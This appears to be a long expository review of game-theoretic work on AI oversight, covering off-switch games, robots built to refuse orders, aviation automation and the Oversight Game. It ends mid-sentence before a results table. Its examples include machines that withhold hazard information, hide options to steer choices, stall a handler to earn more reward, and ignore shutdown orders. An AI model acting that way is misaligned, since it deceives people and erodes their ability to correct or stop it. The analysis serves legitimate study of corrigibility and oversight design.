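In the file example, a person who could read both the code and the version number would approve exactly the code that works, for an average payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. A machine that could look up the version number would also average 2, without asking her. Since the payoffs are equal, they give a designer no reason to prefer either arrangement. A designer who wants people to stay in control for some other reason should give the missing information to the person.

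### More information and less waiting

Garber and colleagues show by example that, between the two extremes, a machine does not always wait more when the human learns more or the machine learns less.

Better information never lowers the payoff of the best joint plan if "worse information" means adding noise to each player's observation separately. Without that condition, the claim fails. Suppose the state is a pair of digits, each 1 or 2, and the action is worth 2 if they differ and −1 if they match. If each player sees one digit, neither can tell whether the digits differ, and the best joint plan earns 3/4. If the human sees only whether the digits differ and the machine sees nothing, the best joint plan earns 1, even though the players have less information between them.

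Whether the machine waits is less predictable than the payoff. In a variant of the file example, the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is type A or type B, with all six combinations equally likely.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, she stops the code when that digit is 1, because running it would be worth −0.75 on average. She approves the code when the version is 2.0. The machine does best to wait for her decision whatever the code is, and the average payoff is 1.

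Once she sees the full version number, she can approve the code on version 1.1 and stop it on version 1.0. This is right for code B but backwards for code A, so the machine waits for her only with code B and runs code A without asking. The average is then 4/3, compared with 7/6 if the machine always waited. She gains from the better information either way, but she gains more if the machine stops asking her about code A, which comes up half the time.

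In the example with a less informed machine, an assistant offers to fix all the bugs in a program, though it sometimes adds new ones. The programmer is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and only she knows which. The assistant can count the bugs.

| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

An assistant that can distinguish few, some and many bugs fixes them unasked if there are many, since both novices and experts benefit. Otherwise it waits for the programmer's decision, and novices approve the fixes while experts refuse. The average payoff is 11/6, the highest possible. An assistant that can't tell "some" from "many" doesn't know whether an expert would lose 1 or gain 2 from the fixes, and it does best to go ahead in both cases. Because it has less information, it waits only when there are few bugs, which is one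 third of cases instead of two thirds, and the average payoff falls to 5/3.

Garber and colleagues explain these results in terms of the sets of states in which the players can arrange for the action to go ahead. New information makes new sets available, and the best joint plan uses the best available set. This may require more waiting or less.

The examples refute the general rule, but they are small and their payoffs were deliberately chosen, so they do not show how often the rule fails. Finding the best joint plan in larger games is also hard. Deciding whether any plan reaches a given payoff is NP-complete, so no known method solves the problem efficiently in every case.

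### Letting the players talk

If private information causes the problem, the obvious remedy is to let the players share it. Garber and colleagues add one round in which both players send messages at the same time, before either acts. The messages have no direct effect on payoffs.

The simple rule holds again if either side can tell the other everything it has observed. The machine can always wait if it can report everything, because its observation becomes redundant, and it never needs to wait if the human can report everything. In the file example, one word is enough for the machine to earn 2 on average, whether it says "legacy" or "modern" and then waits, or hears "1.0" or "2.0" from the human and then decides alone.

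Limited communication can reduce waiting. In the full version of the paper, the machine makes one of three observations and the human one of four. The table is for the case where all twelve combinations are equally likely, with the payoffs scaled down and one of them changed:

| Human observes | Machine observes A1 | Machine observes A2 | Machine observes A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
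| B2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| B3 | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| B4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

(On this scale, the original payoff for B3 and A3 is 1. With that number, always waiting ties with the plan that the proof calls optimal. Changing it to 1.5 breaks the tie and saves the result.)

How often the machine waits depends on how much it can say:

- With no messages, it always waits. The human approves only when she observes B4, and the average payoff is 30/12 = 2.5.
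- With two possible messages, it uses them to tell her whether it has observed A1 or A2, and waits in those cases. It acts unasked on A3, and the average is 39.5/12, or about 3.29. If it also waited on A3, A3 would have to share a message with A1 or A2, and the average would be 3.25.
- With three possible messages, it reports exactly what it has observed and always waits again. The average is 41.5/12, or about 3.46.

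The proof makes A1 and A2 rarer and raises their stakes to match, so the probability of waiting with two messages can be made as small as one likes.

Restricting what the human can say may also make the machine wait less often. In another of the paper's examples, the human can send one of two messages, and the machine waits in two fifths of cases. When Garber and colleagues remove the messages, it waits in one fifth, but it doesn't override her more often. With the messages, it acts without asking her in another fifth of cases, all of them good for her. Without the messages, it never does this, because it switches itself off instead. How often the machine waits is therefore a poor measure of how much control a person has.

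### A question as a warning

In the best plan for the file example, the machine asks only when the code is modern, so the human can infer the code's type from being asked. Garber and colleagues describe waiting for the human's answer as implicit communication. They also study a human who ignores the fact that the machine has asked and decides only from her own observation, because real people may not understand the signal.

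Such a human makes the same choices as before in the file example, and the machine still does best to run legacy code unasked. But better information can now make her worse off. Suppose her observation is 1, 2 or 3 and the machine's is A or B, with these payoffs:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +2 | −3 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 |

If she can tell 1, 2 and 3 apart, she approves only on 1, because 2 is worth −0.5 on average, and the payoff is 1/3. If she can see only whether it is 3, she approves on both 1 and 2. The machine then waits on A and switches itself off on B, which raises the payoff to 1/2. A machine that could choose what she sees would therefore show her less.

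Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item quickly from a top shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, which the operator can't see from the floor. The grasp is worth +430 to her on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, and she puts the probability of a hazard at 30%. She expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49, so she would let the robot proceed even if it asked. Asking would reduce the payoff by 100 without changing her decision, so the robot goes ahead without asking, and the stack falls.

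If she understood that the robot asks only when it has seen a hazard, she would stop it, and the pair would lose 100 instead of 840. The robot puts the probability that this operator minds the hazard at one half, but asking when it sees a hazard would still raise its expected payoff by 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320. Both players want the same outcome and the robot has the relevant fact, but they lack a shared understanding of what a question means.

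### Controlling what the human sees

A machine can also influence a decision by changing what the human observes. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld et al., 2024) defines interference as taking an action that gives the human less information than another action with otherwise identical effects. Even a machine that fully shares the human's goals can have three reasons to interfere.

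A machine may limit or change what a human sees for several reasons. It may have private information that it cannot pass on in any other way. For example, a machine that knows which software versions are compatible with her system may hide the others from a list. It may also change how the options appear so that her choice reveals more about her preferences. Finally, it may give her less information so that she makes fewer mistakes, as when a short summary leads to a better decision than a long manual.

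A person who knows the machine's policy can allow for the interference. If she knows that it hides only incompatible versions, she learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that when they judge interference by the machine's whole policy in this way, rather than one action at a time, at least one of the best joint plans always avoids it. They also prove that the machine never needs to interfere if it and a rational human can freely exchange all their information. But they expect interference to matter in practice, because communication takes time and people and machines sometimes misunderstand each other. Few users know an assistant's policy in detail, either.

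In their simulation, a person chooses one of five products after the machine has hidden any number of them. When the machine had no private information, every hidden product lowered the average payoff. The more private information it had, the more products it had to hide to get the best average payoff. If the person chose almost at random, the machine did best to hide all but one. This has the same effect as overriding her, although she still makes the final choice and the machine never touches an off switch.

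### When the machine wants something else

All of these results assume that the human and the machine share the same payoff, so an override in the best joint plan is good for the human by definition. Garber and colleagues warn that the payoff in the model may be only the closest match to what the human acts to maximise, and may leave out other things she cares about. A machine that avoids shutdown to increase that payoff could then still harm her.

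Economists have studied when to delegate a decision to someone whose interests differ. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, finds that a boss does better to delegate a decision to a better informed subordinate than to ask for a report and decide herself, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. Otherwise, she may keep the decision even though he knows more. Keeping a veto, which is roughly what an off switch provides, typically lowers her expected utility unless the conflict is extreme. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate the formal right to decide from real authority, which depends on who has the information. Giving the subordinate more real authority encourages initiative but reduces the boss's control. He also gains real authority when she is overloaded or must decide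 urgently. An employee who has to approve hundreds of refund requests in an hour may similarly have the formal right to decide but little influence over what happens.

The file example shows how large a conflict has to be before it harms the human. Suppose the machine receives the human's payoff plus a bonus k whenever code runs, perhaps because its designers rewarded it for finishing tasks. It still runs legacy code without asking. With modern code, acting is worth k to it on average and waiting is worth (5 + k)/2, so it waits as long as k is below 5, and the human's average payoff remains 7/4. If k is above 5, the machine runs everything without asking and her payoff drops to 1/2. She would then be better off with a machine that always had to wait, since her payoff would be 1.

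If the machine had to wait but could report the code type, she would earn 2, however large the bonus. The machine would have no reason to lie, because she runs the code on one of the two versions whichever type it reports, and an honest report leads her to choose the version where the code works. This result depends on the symmetry of the example. In Tong's warehouse, the operator lets the grasp proceed unless something warns her, so a robot with a large enough bonus for each retrieval would not tell her about the bracket.

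The human also can't measure the conflict by watching the machine override her. With a bonus of 4, it runs legacy code and asks about modern code, just as it would with no bonus. If the stakes then fell by half while the bonus stayed the same, it would stop asking.

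## Machines that are meant to refuse harmful orders

A guide dog at a kerb will refuse to walk on when a car is coming, even if its handler has told it to go. This is *intelligent disobedience*, which means protecting the person who gave an order by refusing to follow it. Trainers want the dog to override its handler here because it can see a car that the handler can't.

In the earlier models, a machine that shares the human's payoff sometimes gains by disobeying her, because it has learned what she prefers or knows a fact that she doesn't. A designer can also encourage refusal directly, by rewarding a machine for each harmful order it blocks. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) studies what a handler and her guide would do under such rewards.

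### A game in which the machine can block

In the off-switch game, the machine proposes an action and the human can stop it. Hornig and Mirsky reverse the roles. If the guide is a robot, each round goes like this:

1. The handler proposes a move, which may be goal-reaching, harmful or neutral. She can recognise a goal-reaching move, but harmful and neutral moves seem the same to her.
2. The robot, which can tell all three apart, either obeys or blocks the move.
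3. If the robot obeys, the move goes ahead. If it blocks the move, nothing changes.
4. The game ends if the handler has reached her goal or come to harm. Otherwise, a new round begins.

The payoffs in each round are:

| Move proposed | Handler's payoff if the robot obeys | Robot's payoff if it obeys | Handler's payoff if the robot blocks | Robot's payoff if it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-reaching | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
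| Harmful | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The robot and its handler do not have a common payoff, because the robot earns nothing when the handler reaches her goal. Hornig and Mirsky consider this an advantage for designers, since the robot can focus on danger and doesn't need information about her destination.

If the game lasts one round, the robot does best to block harmful moves and obey all others. When a goal-reaching move is available, the handler proposes it, the robot obeys, and they earn 1 and 0. When none is available, she can't earn more than 0, and the robot keeps her from earning less, so every proposal is equally good for her. (One sentence in the paper has the robot block neutral moves too when the goal is within reach. The strategy printed beside it has the robot obey them, which fits the payoffs, because blocking a neutral move loses the robot 1.)

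### Safety traps

In a longer game, the handler can get stuck somewhere safe. Suppose she steps onto a traffic island and every way off it leads into moving traffic. The robot blocks her each time she tries to leave, so she stays unharmed but never gets home. Hornig and Mirsky call this a *safety trap*, a set of states in which no move reaches the goal and every harmless move leads to another state in the set.

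The robot earns a reward of 1 for each harmful move it blocks, and later rewards count as much as early ones, so its total reward on the island can grow without limit. The reward scheme therefore favors being in a trap over being at the handler's front door.

Hornig and Mirsky argue that the pair will still reach the goal whenever a safe route exists. They reason backwards from the end of the game:

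1. One move from the goal, the handler can recognise the right move and keep proposing it. The robot loses 1 each time it blocks her and loses nothing by obeying, so it obeys.
2. Further back, she can't tell which moves are safe. She chooses at random among those that might lead towards the goal, and relies on the robot to block the harmful ones.
3. Repeating this argument for games of any length, they conclude that the pair reach the goal in a finite number of moves if it can be reached at all. If it can't, the game began in a trap.

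The first step is sound, but the second doesn't follow from the payoffs. Suppose the handler stands at a kerb and can go in three directions. Two lead into traffic, and the third leads along the pavement to a spot where she will recognise her own door. She picks a direction at random each time. A robot that blocks only harmful moves will block an average of two before she picks the safe direction, so its expected payoff is 2.

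When she does pick the safe direction, a robot that obeys earns nothing more, because she is about to go home. A robot that blocks her loses 1 but can then expect to earn another 2, so blocking a harmless order has an expected gain of 1. The same is true the next time she picks the safe direction. She can't easily catch the robot doing this, because she doesn't know which directions are harmful. In this example, the robot has a reason to keep her at the kerb whenever she is more likely to propose a harmful direction than the safe one.

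The problem is that the design rewards the robot for each harm it blocks, so the robot gains from having more harms to block. A designer could remove that reward and keep the penalties for obeying a harmful order and for blocking a harmless one. The robot would still block harmful moves and obey the rest, but it would gain nothing by delaying the human.

Even with this change, the robot would let her walk onto the traffic island, because that step is harmless in itself and the robot would lose 1 by blocking it. To keep her out of traps, the robot would need some reward for getting her home, and it would have to know where home is. Those additions would take away some of the simplicity that Hornig and Mirsky value.

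They also assume that the world never changes. This makes traps look worse than they often are, since real traffic stops at a red light and the handler can then leave the island. But a changing world also makes the robot's task harder, because a move that was safe when she ordered it may be dangerous a second later. Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge this limit and add that traps become especially dangerous if the robot can make mistakes. If it misses one harmful move in a hundred, a handler who proposes 69 harmful moves has about an even chance of coming to harm.

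### When the sensor is imperfect

The robot in the game always knows which moves are harmful. Suppose instead that it relies on a sensor, and that 1% of orders are hazardous. The sensor raises an alarm for 99% of the hazardous orders and, by mistake, for 2% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 orders:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Safe | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |

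Only a third of the sensor's alarms (99 of 297) are real. Safe orders are so much more common than hazardous ones that even the sensor's small error rate produces more false alarms than true ones.

Let H be the harm done by obeying a hazardous order, and V the value lost by refusing a safe one. After an alarm, obeying causes an average loss of H/3, and refusing causes an average loss of 2V/3. Refusing is better only if H is more than twice V.

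This condition is easy to meet at a kerb, because being hit by a car is far worse than losing a few seconds. It is harder to meet in an office. A refund assistant that would lose 4 by refusing a good refund and 6 by paying a harmful one should obey the employee despite the alarm. The robot in the game would do equally well by blocking or obeying, since both have an expected payoff of −1/3 at these odds.

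The answer also depends on how common hazards are. If only one order in a thousand is hazardous, about one alarm in 21 is real, and H has to be more than 20 times V for refusing to be worthwhile. A robot set up on a dangerous test course will therefore refuse too often when it is used in quiet streets.

Even when refusing after an alarm is the best policy, two out of three refusals are mistakes. If the handler gets annoyed and switches the robot off, she loses its protection against hazards it would have detected.

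### Explaining a refusal

A robot that can only obey or block can't tell its handler why it has stopped. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, describes a fuller process, based on earlier work with Peter Stone, in which an outright override is the last resort:

1. The robot has standing aims, such as keeping the handler safe.
2. It works out what she wants at the moment.
3. It infers the plan behind her order.
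4. It checks whether that plan is consistent with her immediate aim and its standing ones.
5. If it finds a conflict, it proposes another plan, asks her to clarify or, if necessary, overrides her.

The third step could keep the handler off the traffic island. In Mirsky's example, the next turn is safe, but the guide robot recognises that the route leads to a crossing the handler can't use safely. It immediately proposes another route to her destination. However, the robot now has to guess her plan as well as detect danger, and if it guesses wrong, it will object to turns that wouldn't have led her into danger.

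Mirsky also ranks kinds of disobedience by how much autonomy the machine has. A guide dog that refuses to cross is fairly low on the scale, and one that pulls its handler around an obstacle is a level higher. A warehouse robot that breaks through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire is near the top. It ignores a general limit that people set on its behaviour, so a mistake could do much more damage than a guide dog's unnecessary stop at a kerb.

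Mirsky recommends studying disobedience first in settings where the machine fully shares its human teammates' aims, has clear limits on what it may do, and remains under its designers' ultimate control. The first condition is close to the off-switch game's assumption that the machine pursues the human's utility. Mirsky is also concerned that people could exploit a machine's ability to disobey by persuading it to override its own safeguards.

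Some robots can already give reasons for refusing an order. *Sorry, I Can’t Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) lists five conditions for accepting one. The robot must know how to carry out the order, be physically able to, and be free to do so now. Its role must oblige it to obey the person giving the order, and the action must not violate any norm.

In their demonstration, a small humanoid robot stands at the edge of a surface, and a woman orders it to walk forward. The robot refuses, explaining that its sonar detects no support ahead. When she repeats the order, it objects that walking forward is unsafe. She then promises to catch it and gives the order again, and it walks. One of its rules treats walking off an edge as harmful unless there is an exception, and her promise provides one.

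She learned from the robot's explanation which fact mattered, and she knew a relevant fact that the robot didn't. Explaining can therefore lose much less than refusing by mistake. With the imperfect sensor, refusing after every alarm loses 2V/3 per alarm, while explaining the alarm loses only the time it takes, if the person can then tell whether the danger is real. A blind handler often can't check for a car, so the explanation may change nothing for her.

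The robot also accepted what the person said without checking it, so a liar could have made it walk off the edge. Briggs and Scheutz present the demonstration as a proof of concept, and they hand-coded the procedure for looking up reasons.

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* proposes that users may overrule a machine's refusal when it is meant to protect themselves, but not when it is meant to protect the surroundings, because nearby workers can't consent to the risk. It also lets users overrule refusals of unethical or illegal orders if they accept liability. These two rules are hard to reconcile. In one of the paper's examples, a robot refuses to send phishing emails. The second rule would let a user who accepts liability overrule that refusal, even though the recipients haven't consented to the risk either.

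A robot's refusal can influence people even when they are able to insist. *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues) reviews experiments in which people told a robot to knock down towers of cans, including a red one it had just built. The robot protested about the red tower and gave in only after three repeated requests. Nearly all the participants who still had other towers left responded by sending the robot to those instead. Of those who came back to the red tower, between a third and a half gave up before the robot gave in. A hidden operator controlled the robot, so the experiments tested people's reactions rather than a machine's judgement.

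Briggs and colleagues also showed 58 people videos of a robot declining either to give a hint in a board game or to look inside someone's wallet. Viewers found a stern rebuke too harsh for the hint request, and there was weaker evidence that they found a polite question too mild for the wallet request. A robot that refuses often because it mistakes many harmless orders for harmful ones may therefore do better to object gently.

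### Fighter aircraft that pull up by themselves

Explanations don't help a pilot who has lost consciousness. In *Point of Recovery*, an article for the US Air Force's *Airman* magazine, Shapiro describes a student who passed out during a turn of more than 8 G, or eight times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from more than three miles to under 4,400 feet within seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then took control, rolled the aircraft upright and made it climb.

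The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot doesn't respond to a prompt, the system rolls the aircraft level, pulls up at 5 G and then returns control to the pilot. Like the robot in the game, it must detect danger but doesn't need information about the purpose of the flight.

Its designers required the system, in order of priority, to do no harm, not interfere with the pilot's work, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because pilots can switch the system off, and it protects nobody when it is off. Pilots of light aircraft often ignore or disable safety systems that interrupt them unnecessarily, according to *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration.

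To find out what pilots would tolerate, the developers had them fly towards the ground and pull up at the limit of their comfort. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* how these flights defined a *nuisance budget*, the interval in which the system has to act. It begins when pilots would no longer find an automatic pull-up premature and ends at the last moment the aircraft can still clear the ground.

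Acting late reduces false alarms. Many pilots who dive towards a mountain intend to pull up, and several seconds before impact the system can't distinguish them from unconscious pilots. By the last moment, almost all of those who intended to pull up have done so, so the chance that an alarm is real is far higher than one in three. A mistaken override at that point also takes control from the pilot only briefly.

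Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, who trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. The pilots also liked a display of two arrows that move toward each other as the system gets closer to acting. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who trust the system too much might fly more recklessly because they expect it to save them.

At first, the developers let pilots override the system at any time. According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, tests showed that a wrong input lasting 0.3 seconds could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of altitude. The developers then blocked the pilot's roll and yaw controls during a recovery, though pilots could still pull up harder or turn the system off with a switch on the control stick. This keeps a confused pilot from accidentally disrupting the recovery while still letting a conscious pilot stop it.

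The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System has saved 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to Air Force Safety Center figures in The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022). AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that developed the system, reports in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that the ground collisions it is designed to prevent cause 75% of F-16 fatalities, and that the system can prevent 98% of them.

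### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off. All 189 people on board died, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. The aircraft was a Boeing 737 MAX 8, whose Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could push the nose down automatically. Boeing did not design MCAS to rescue unconscious pilots. On this flight, it pushed the nose down while the crew were trying to keep the aircraft in the air.

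MCAS responded to the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, because a wing loses lift when this angle is too large. The Indonesian investigators' report, KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), found that the system took its data from a single sensor, which was faulty. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) notes that the official report listed nine contributing factors, so the sensor was not the only cause. Five months after the Lion Air crash, a similar malfunction caused another 737 MAX to crash in Ethiopia, killing 157 people, according to HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*.

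The game assumes that nothing changes when the robot blocks a move, so a mistaken refusal wastes only time. This assumption seems harmless for a guide dog, but the accident shows that it fails for an aircraft in flight, which can't stand still. A system that overrides the pilot has to steer the aircraft somewhere. If a mistaken override can do as much damage as the hazard it is meant to prevent, V is as large as H. An alarm then justifies an override only if it is right more than half the time, and the imperfect sensor's alarms are right only a third of the time.

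A second sensor would make false alarms much rarer. Suppose the robot acts only when two sensors agree, each as accurate as the one in the example, and their errors are independent. Out of 10,000 orders, they would jointly detect about 98 of the 100 hazards and raise only about four false alarms, so 96% of alarms would be real. The robot would miss roughly one more hazard than it would with a single sensor.

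Checking a broken sensor twice brings no such gain, because it is likely to give the same wrong reading again. The 2% false alarm rate is also misleading in that case, because it describes occasional errors across many orders, whereas a broken sensor can produce a false alarm every time. After the accident, Boeing redesigned MCAS to use both of the aircraft's angle-of-attack sensors, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

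The two aircraft systems also differed in what their pilots knew. F-16 pilots can see when Auto GCAS is about to act and know which switch stops it. KNKT's investigation found that the Lion Air crew had not been told about MCAS, which they had to deal with while it was pushing the nose down.

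## Costly oversight, repeated decisions and several machines

Pilots switch off a safety system that interrupts them too often, and an employee might do the same to an assistant that asks her about every refund. The off-switch game can't represent this, because premise 5 assumes that asking has no downside. Premise 6 also limits the game to one machine and one decision, whereas a shop's assistant handles refund claims all day and may share the work with other software.

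### The price of a question

The refund assistant gains 1.8 by asking a rational employee when it puts the chance of a good payment at 70%, but only 0.3 at 95%. If each question takes up time worth 0.5 to her, the assistant asks in the first case and pays without asking in the second.

If asking costs 0.5, the assistant asks only when it puts the chance of a good payment between 12.5% and about 92%. Below that range it refuses the claim without asking, and above that range it pays without asking. Before subtracting the cost, the gain from asking peaks at 2.4, when the chance is 60%, so the assistant would never ask at a cost above 2.4. Benavoli and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about penalties on messages.

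This kind of override can benefit the employee. At 95%, she saves 0.5 per claim in time and loses 0.3 through harmful payments she would have stopped. But the benefit depends on how accurate the assistant's estimate is. If the true chance is 85%, she still saves 0.5 but loses 0.9.

Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, show that the time it takes to answer questions also undermines a remedy for human mistakes. They argue that people judge long, branching plans less accurately than single actions, so a machine that proposes such plans has more reason to disregard the human's answer. One remedy is for the human to approve only plans that require the machine to ask her about every small step. The number of questions then grows in proportion to the number of steps. At 0.5 per question, a ten-step refund would use up 5 units of her time, but a good refund is worth only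 4, so the best machine would skip some of the questions.

A commenter on the post doubts that people can safely judge small steps, because someone who had to approve each bit that a machine sends over the internet would have no idea what the bits would do. One of the authors shares this concern in a reply and adds that nobody knows how to choose the right size of step. Making paperclips, running a paperclip factory and bending a piece of wire can each count as one action.

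A machine could shut down whenever someone tells it to, but wait for approval only when it is unsure. Freedman and Gleave suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree so that the term can cover such machines. In a comment, Gleave prefers a machine like this, provided its uncertainty is calibrated, to one that seeks approval for every minor action.

### A switch that ends later decisions too

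If the assistant has a hundred claims to handle, switching it off during the first also ends its work on the other 99. Suppose the employee can only approve a payment or switch the assistant off for good, and the first payment is worth −6. The remaining claims are worth about 102 to her, even though some of those payments will be harmful too, so she does better to approve. With these numbers, a rational employee would stop a harmful payment only if it came among the last three claims. On earlier claims, the assistant could learn nothing from her approval about whether a payment was good.

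Freedman and Gleave give an example in which a machine has a hundred rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1, but doesn't know these values. It proposes the harmful action, and the human orders it to shut down. The machine learns from the order that this action is bad, but remains just as unsure about the other one. If it stays on, it can propose the other action next and then earn 1 in each of the remaining 99 rounds. So it ignores the order and takes no action in the current round.

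They fix this by giving the human another reply, which rejects the proposal but leaves the machine running. A rational human will use that reply as long as some other action is worth taking. An order to shut down therefore means that no other action is worth taking, so the machine has no reason to stay on. The employee also benefits, because she can stop every harmful payment and keep using the assistant.

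The repair works only if the human never orders a shutdown by mistake. If asking again does not reduce the machine's payoff and she is usually right, a machine that stays on and asks again risks nothing and may recover 99 rounds of useful work, whereas the one-round game had no later work to recover. Even if the extra question lowers the payoff by 0.5, the machine gains by disobeying when it estimates the chance of a mistake at more than about 0.5%.

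In these examples the disobedient machine mostly pauses or looks for more information, and is unlikely to carry out the action the human has just rejected. Freedman and Gleave take this to suggest that corrigibility may fail gracefully. That seems fair for their examples, where pausing is harmless, but it would offer little reassurance if the human wanted the machine off for a reason not included in the payoffs.

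### A human who also chooses when to look

A busy employee does not give every claim her attention. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, model her choice about when to pay attention alongside the machine's choice about when to ask. Each step of their game runs like this:

1. A trained system, whose behaviour stays fixed, proposes an action.
2. A control layer around that system chooses to *play*, which means carrying out the action, or to *ask*. At the same moment, the human chooses to *trust* or to *oversee*.
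3. If the machine asks and the human oversees, she can replace the action or shut the machine off. Otherwise, the action goes ahead.
4. Both players receive a reward, and the game moves on to a new situation, or *state*.

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine plays** | Action goes ahead | Action goes ahead |
| **Machine asks** | Action goes ahead | Human can correct it or shut the machine off |

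Playing is an override because the human can't stop the action even if she is watching. Overman and Bayati rule out forced intervention to isolate what would lead a machine to ask. Their machine's reasons for asking come from the rewards in the game, not from trying to learn what the human values, so they remain when it has nothing left to learn about her.

### When more autonomy cannot hurt the human

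Overman and Bayati's main theorem is about *Markov potential games*. "Markov" means that the current state and the players' moves determine the chances of what comes next. In a potential game, both players share a function Φ, the *potential*. If either player changes policy while the other does not, that player's expected total reward changes by the same amount as Φ. Each player's total is therefore Φ plus a remainder that only the other player's policy can affect. The simplest case is a game with a common payoff, where Φ is the shared total and the remainders are zero.

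Suppose the machine switches from asking to playing in one state, and the human's policy stays the same. The theorem says that if the machine gains from this, the human doesn't lose:

1. The machine's remainder depends only on the human's policy, which hasn't changed. Its gain therefore equals the rise in Φ.
2. The human's gain is the rise in Φ plus the change in her own remainder.
3. By assumption, her remainder does not fall when the machine asks less. Overman and Bayati call this the *ask-burden assumption*.
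4. If the machine's gain is zero or more, hers is too.

The ask-burden assumption is much stronger than its name suggests. Steps 1 and 2 imply that the change in the human's remainder is her gain minus the machine's gain. The assumption that this change is never negative therefore means that she gains at least as much as the machine whenever it stops asking. The conclusion then follows immediately, and the potential is hardly needed.

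The assumption holds automatically when the human and the machine share a payoff. Overman and Bayati also give a case in which the two rewards may differ. In this case, oversight can only shut the machine off, each question lowers the human's payoff, and letting the action proceed is worth at least as much to her as to the machine. The last condition excludes the machine people would worry about most, one that gains more from an action than they do. An assistant that receives a bonus for every refund it pays would violate this condition.

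Even in this case, the players share a payoff apart from the penalty for asking questions. Suppose there is a single decision, with an action worth h to the human and a to the machine. The action goes ahead in three cells of the table above, and Φ must be the same in all three, because the machine's choice doesn't affect its own reward if the human trusts, and the human's choice doesn't affect her own reward if the machine plays. In the fourth cell the machine shuts down. Moving there from "play, oversee" loses the machine a, and moving there from "ask, trust" loses the human h. Φ must fall by the same amount in both moves, so a and h must be equal.

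Overman and Bayati prove a weaker guarantee for players who share most of their reward. Suppose each player's private part is at most κ per step. If the machine benefits from switching to playing, the switch can lower the human's total reward by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount factor γ. At γ = 0.99, a private reward of up to 0.1 per step allows a worst-case loss of 40, so the guarantee is weak over long tasks.

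### Two ways to settle down

In their experiments, Overman and Bayati use a shared payoff that penalises asking, overseeing and unsafe actions. Designers don't need to know the original system's goal, but they must specify which actions are unsafe in each state. According to the theory, players who each keep improving their own policy will approach a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of policies in which neither player can gain by changing alone.

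With the penalties from one of their experiments, the shared payoffs at a single dangerous step are:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine plays** | −50 | −50.1 |
| **Machine asks** | −50.1 | −0.2 |

The best outcome by far is for the machine to ask and the human to oversee, and this is an equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for the machine to play and the human to trust, because asking lowers the payoff by 0.1 if the human always trusts, and so does overseeing if the machine always plays. Overman and Bayati prove that whenever safe pairs of policies exist, one of them needs the least oversight, and neither player can reduce that oversight alone without giving up safety. Their proof doesn't rule out the unsafe equilibrium, in which the machine plays and the human trusts.

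Whether the players reach this outcome depends on where they start. If the human oversees more than 0.1/50, or 0.2%, of the time, the machine gains by asking. This threshold is low because the harm is so large. If the harm were 1 instead of 50, the threshold would be 10%. A human who has almost stopped checking can therefore teach a machine to stop asking, even though they both want exactly the same thing.

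In the experiments, both players began by intervening about half the time, well clear of the trap. The first experiment used a grid of 10 by 12 squares. Overman and Bayati trained a system to reach a goal by efficient dirt paths, then put lava on those paths in three places. The human could recognise danger but did not know the way, so she corrected the machine by choosing a safe move at random. Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training. Both players' intervention rates fell to 28.2%, so the machine still asked at more than a quarter of its steps. In a variant where the players had different private costs, they settled on different rates but still avoided all the lava.

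Overman and Bayati then built 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a collection of tasks in which an AI assistant uses tools such as email and payment services. In one, a user asks the assistant to place a first trade on Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, without saying how much to trade or whether to buy or sell. Two copies of a language model with 30.5 billion parameters played the machine and the human. Overman and Bayati trained them separately on 114 scenarios and tested them on the other 30. Averaged over ten training runs, the results were:

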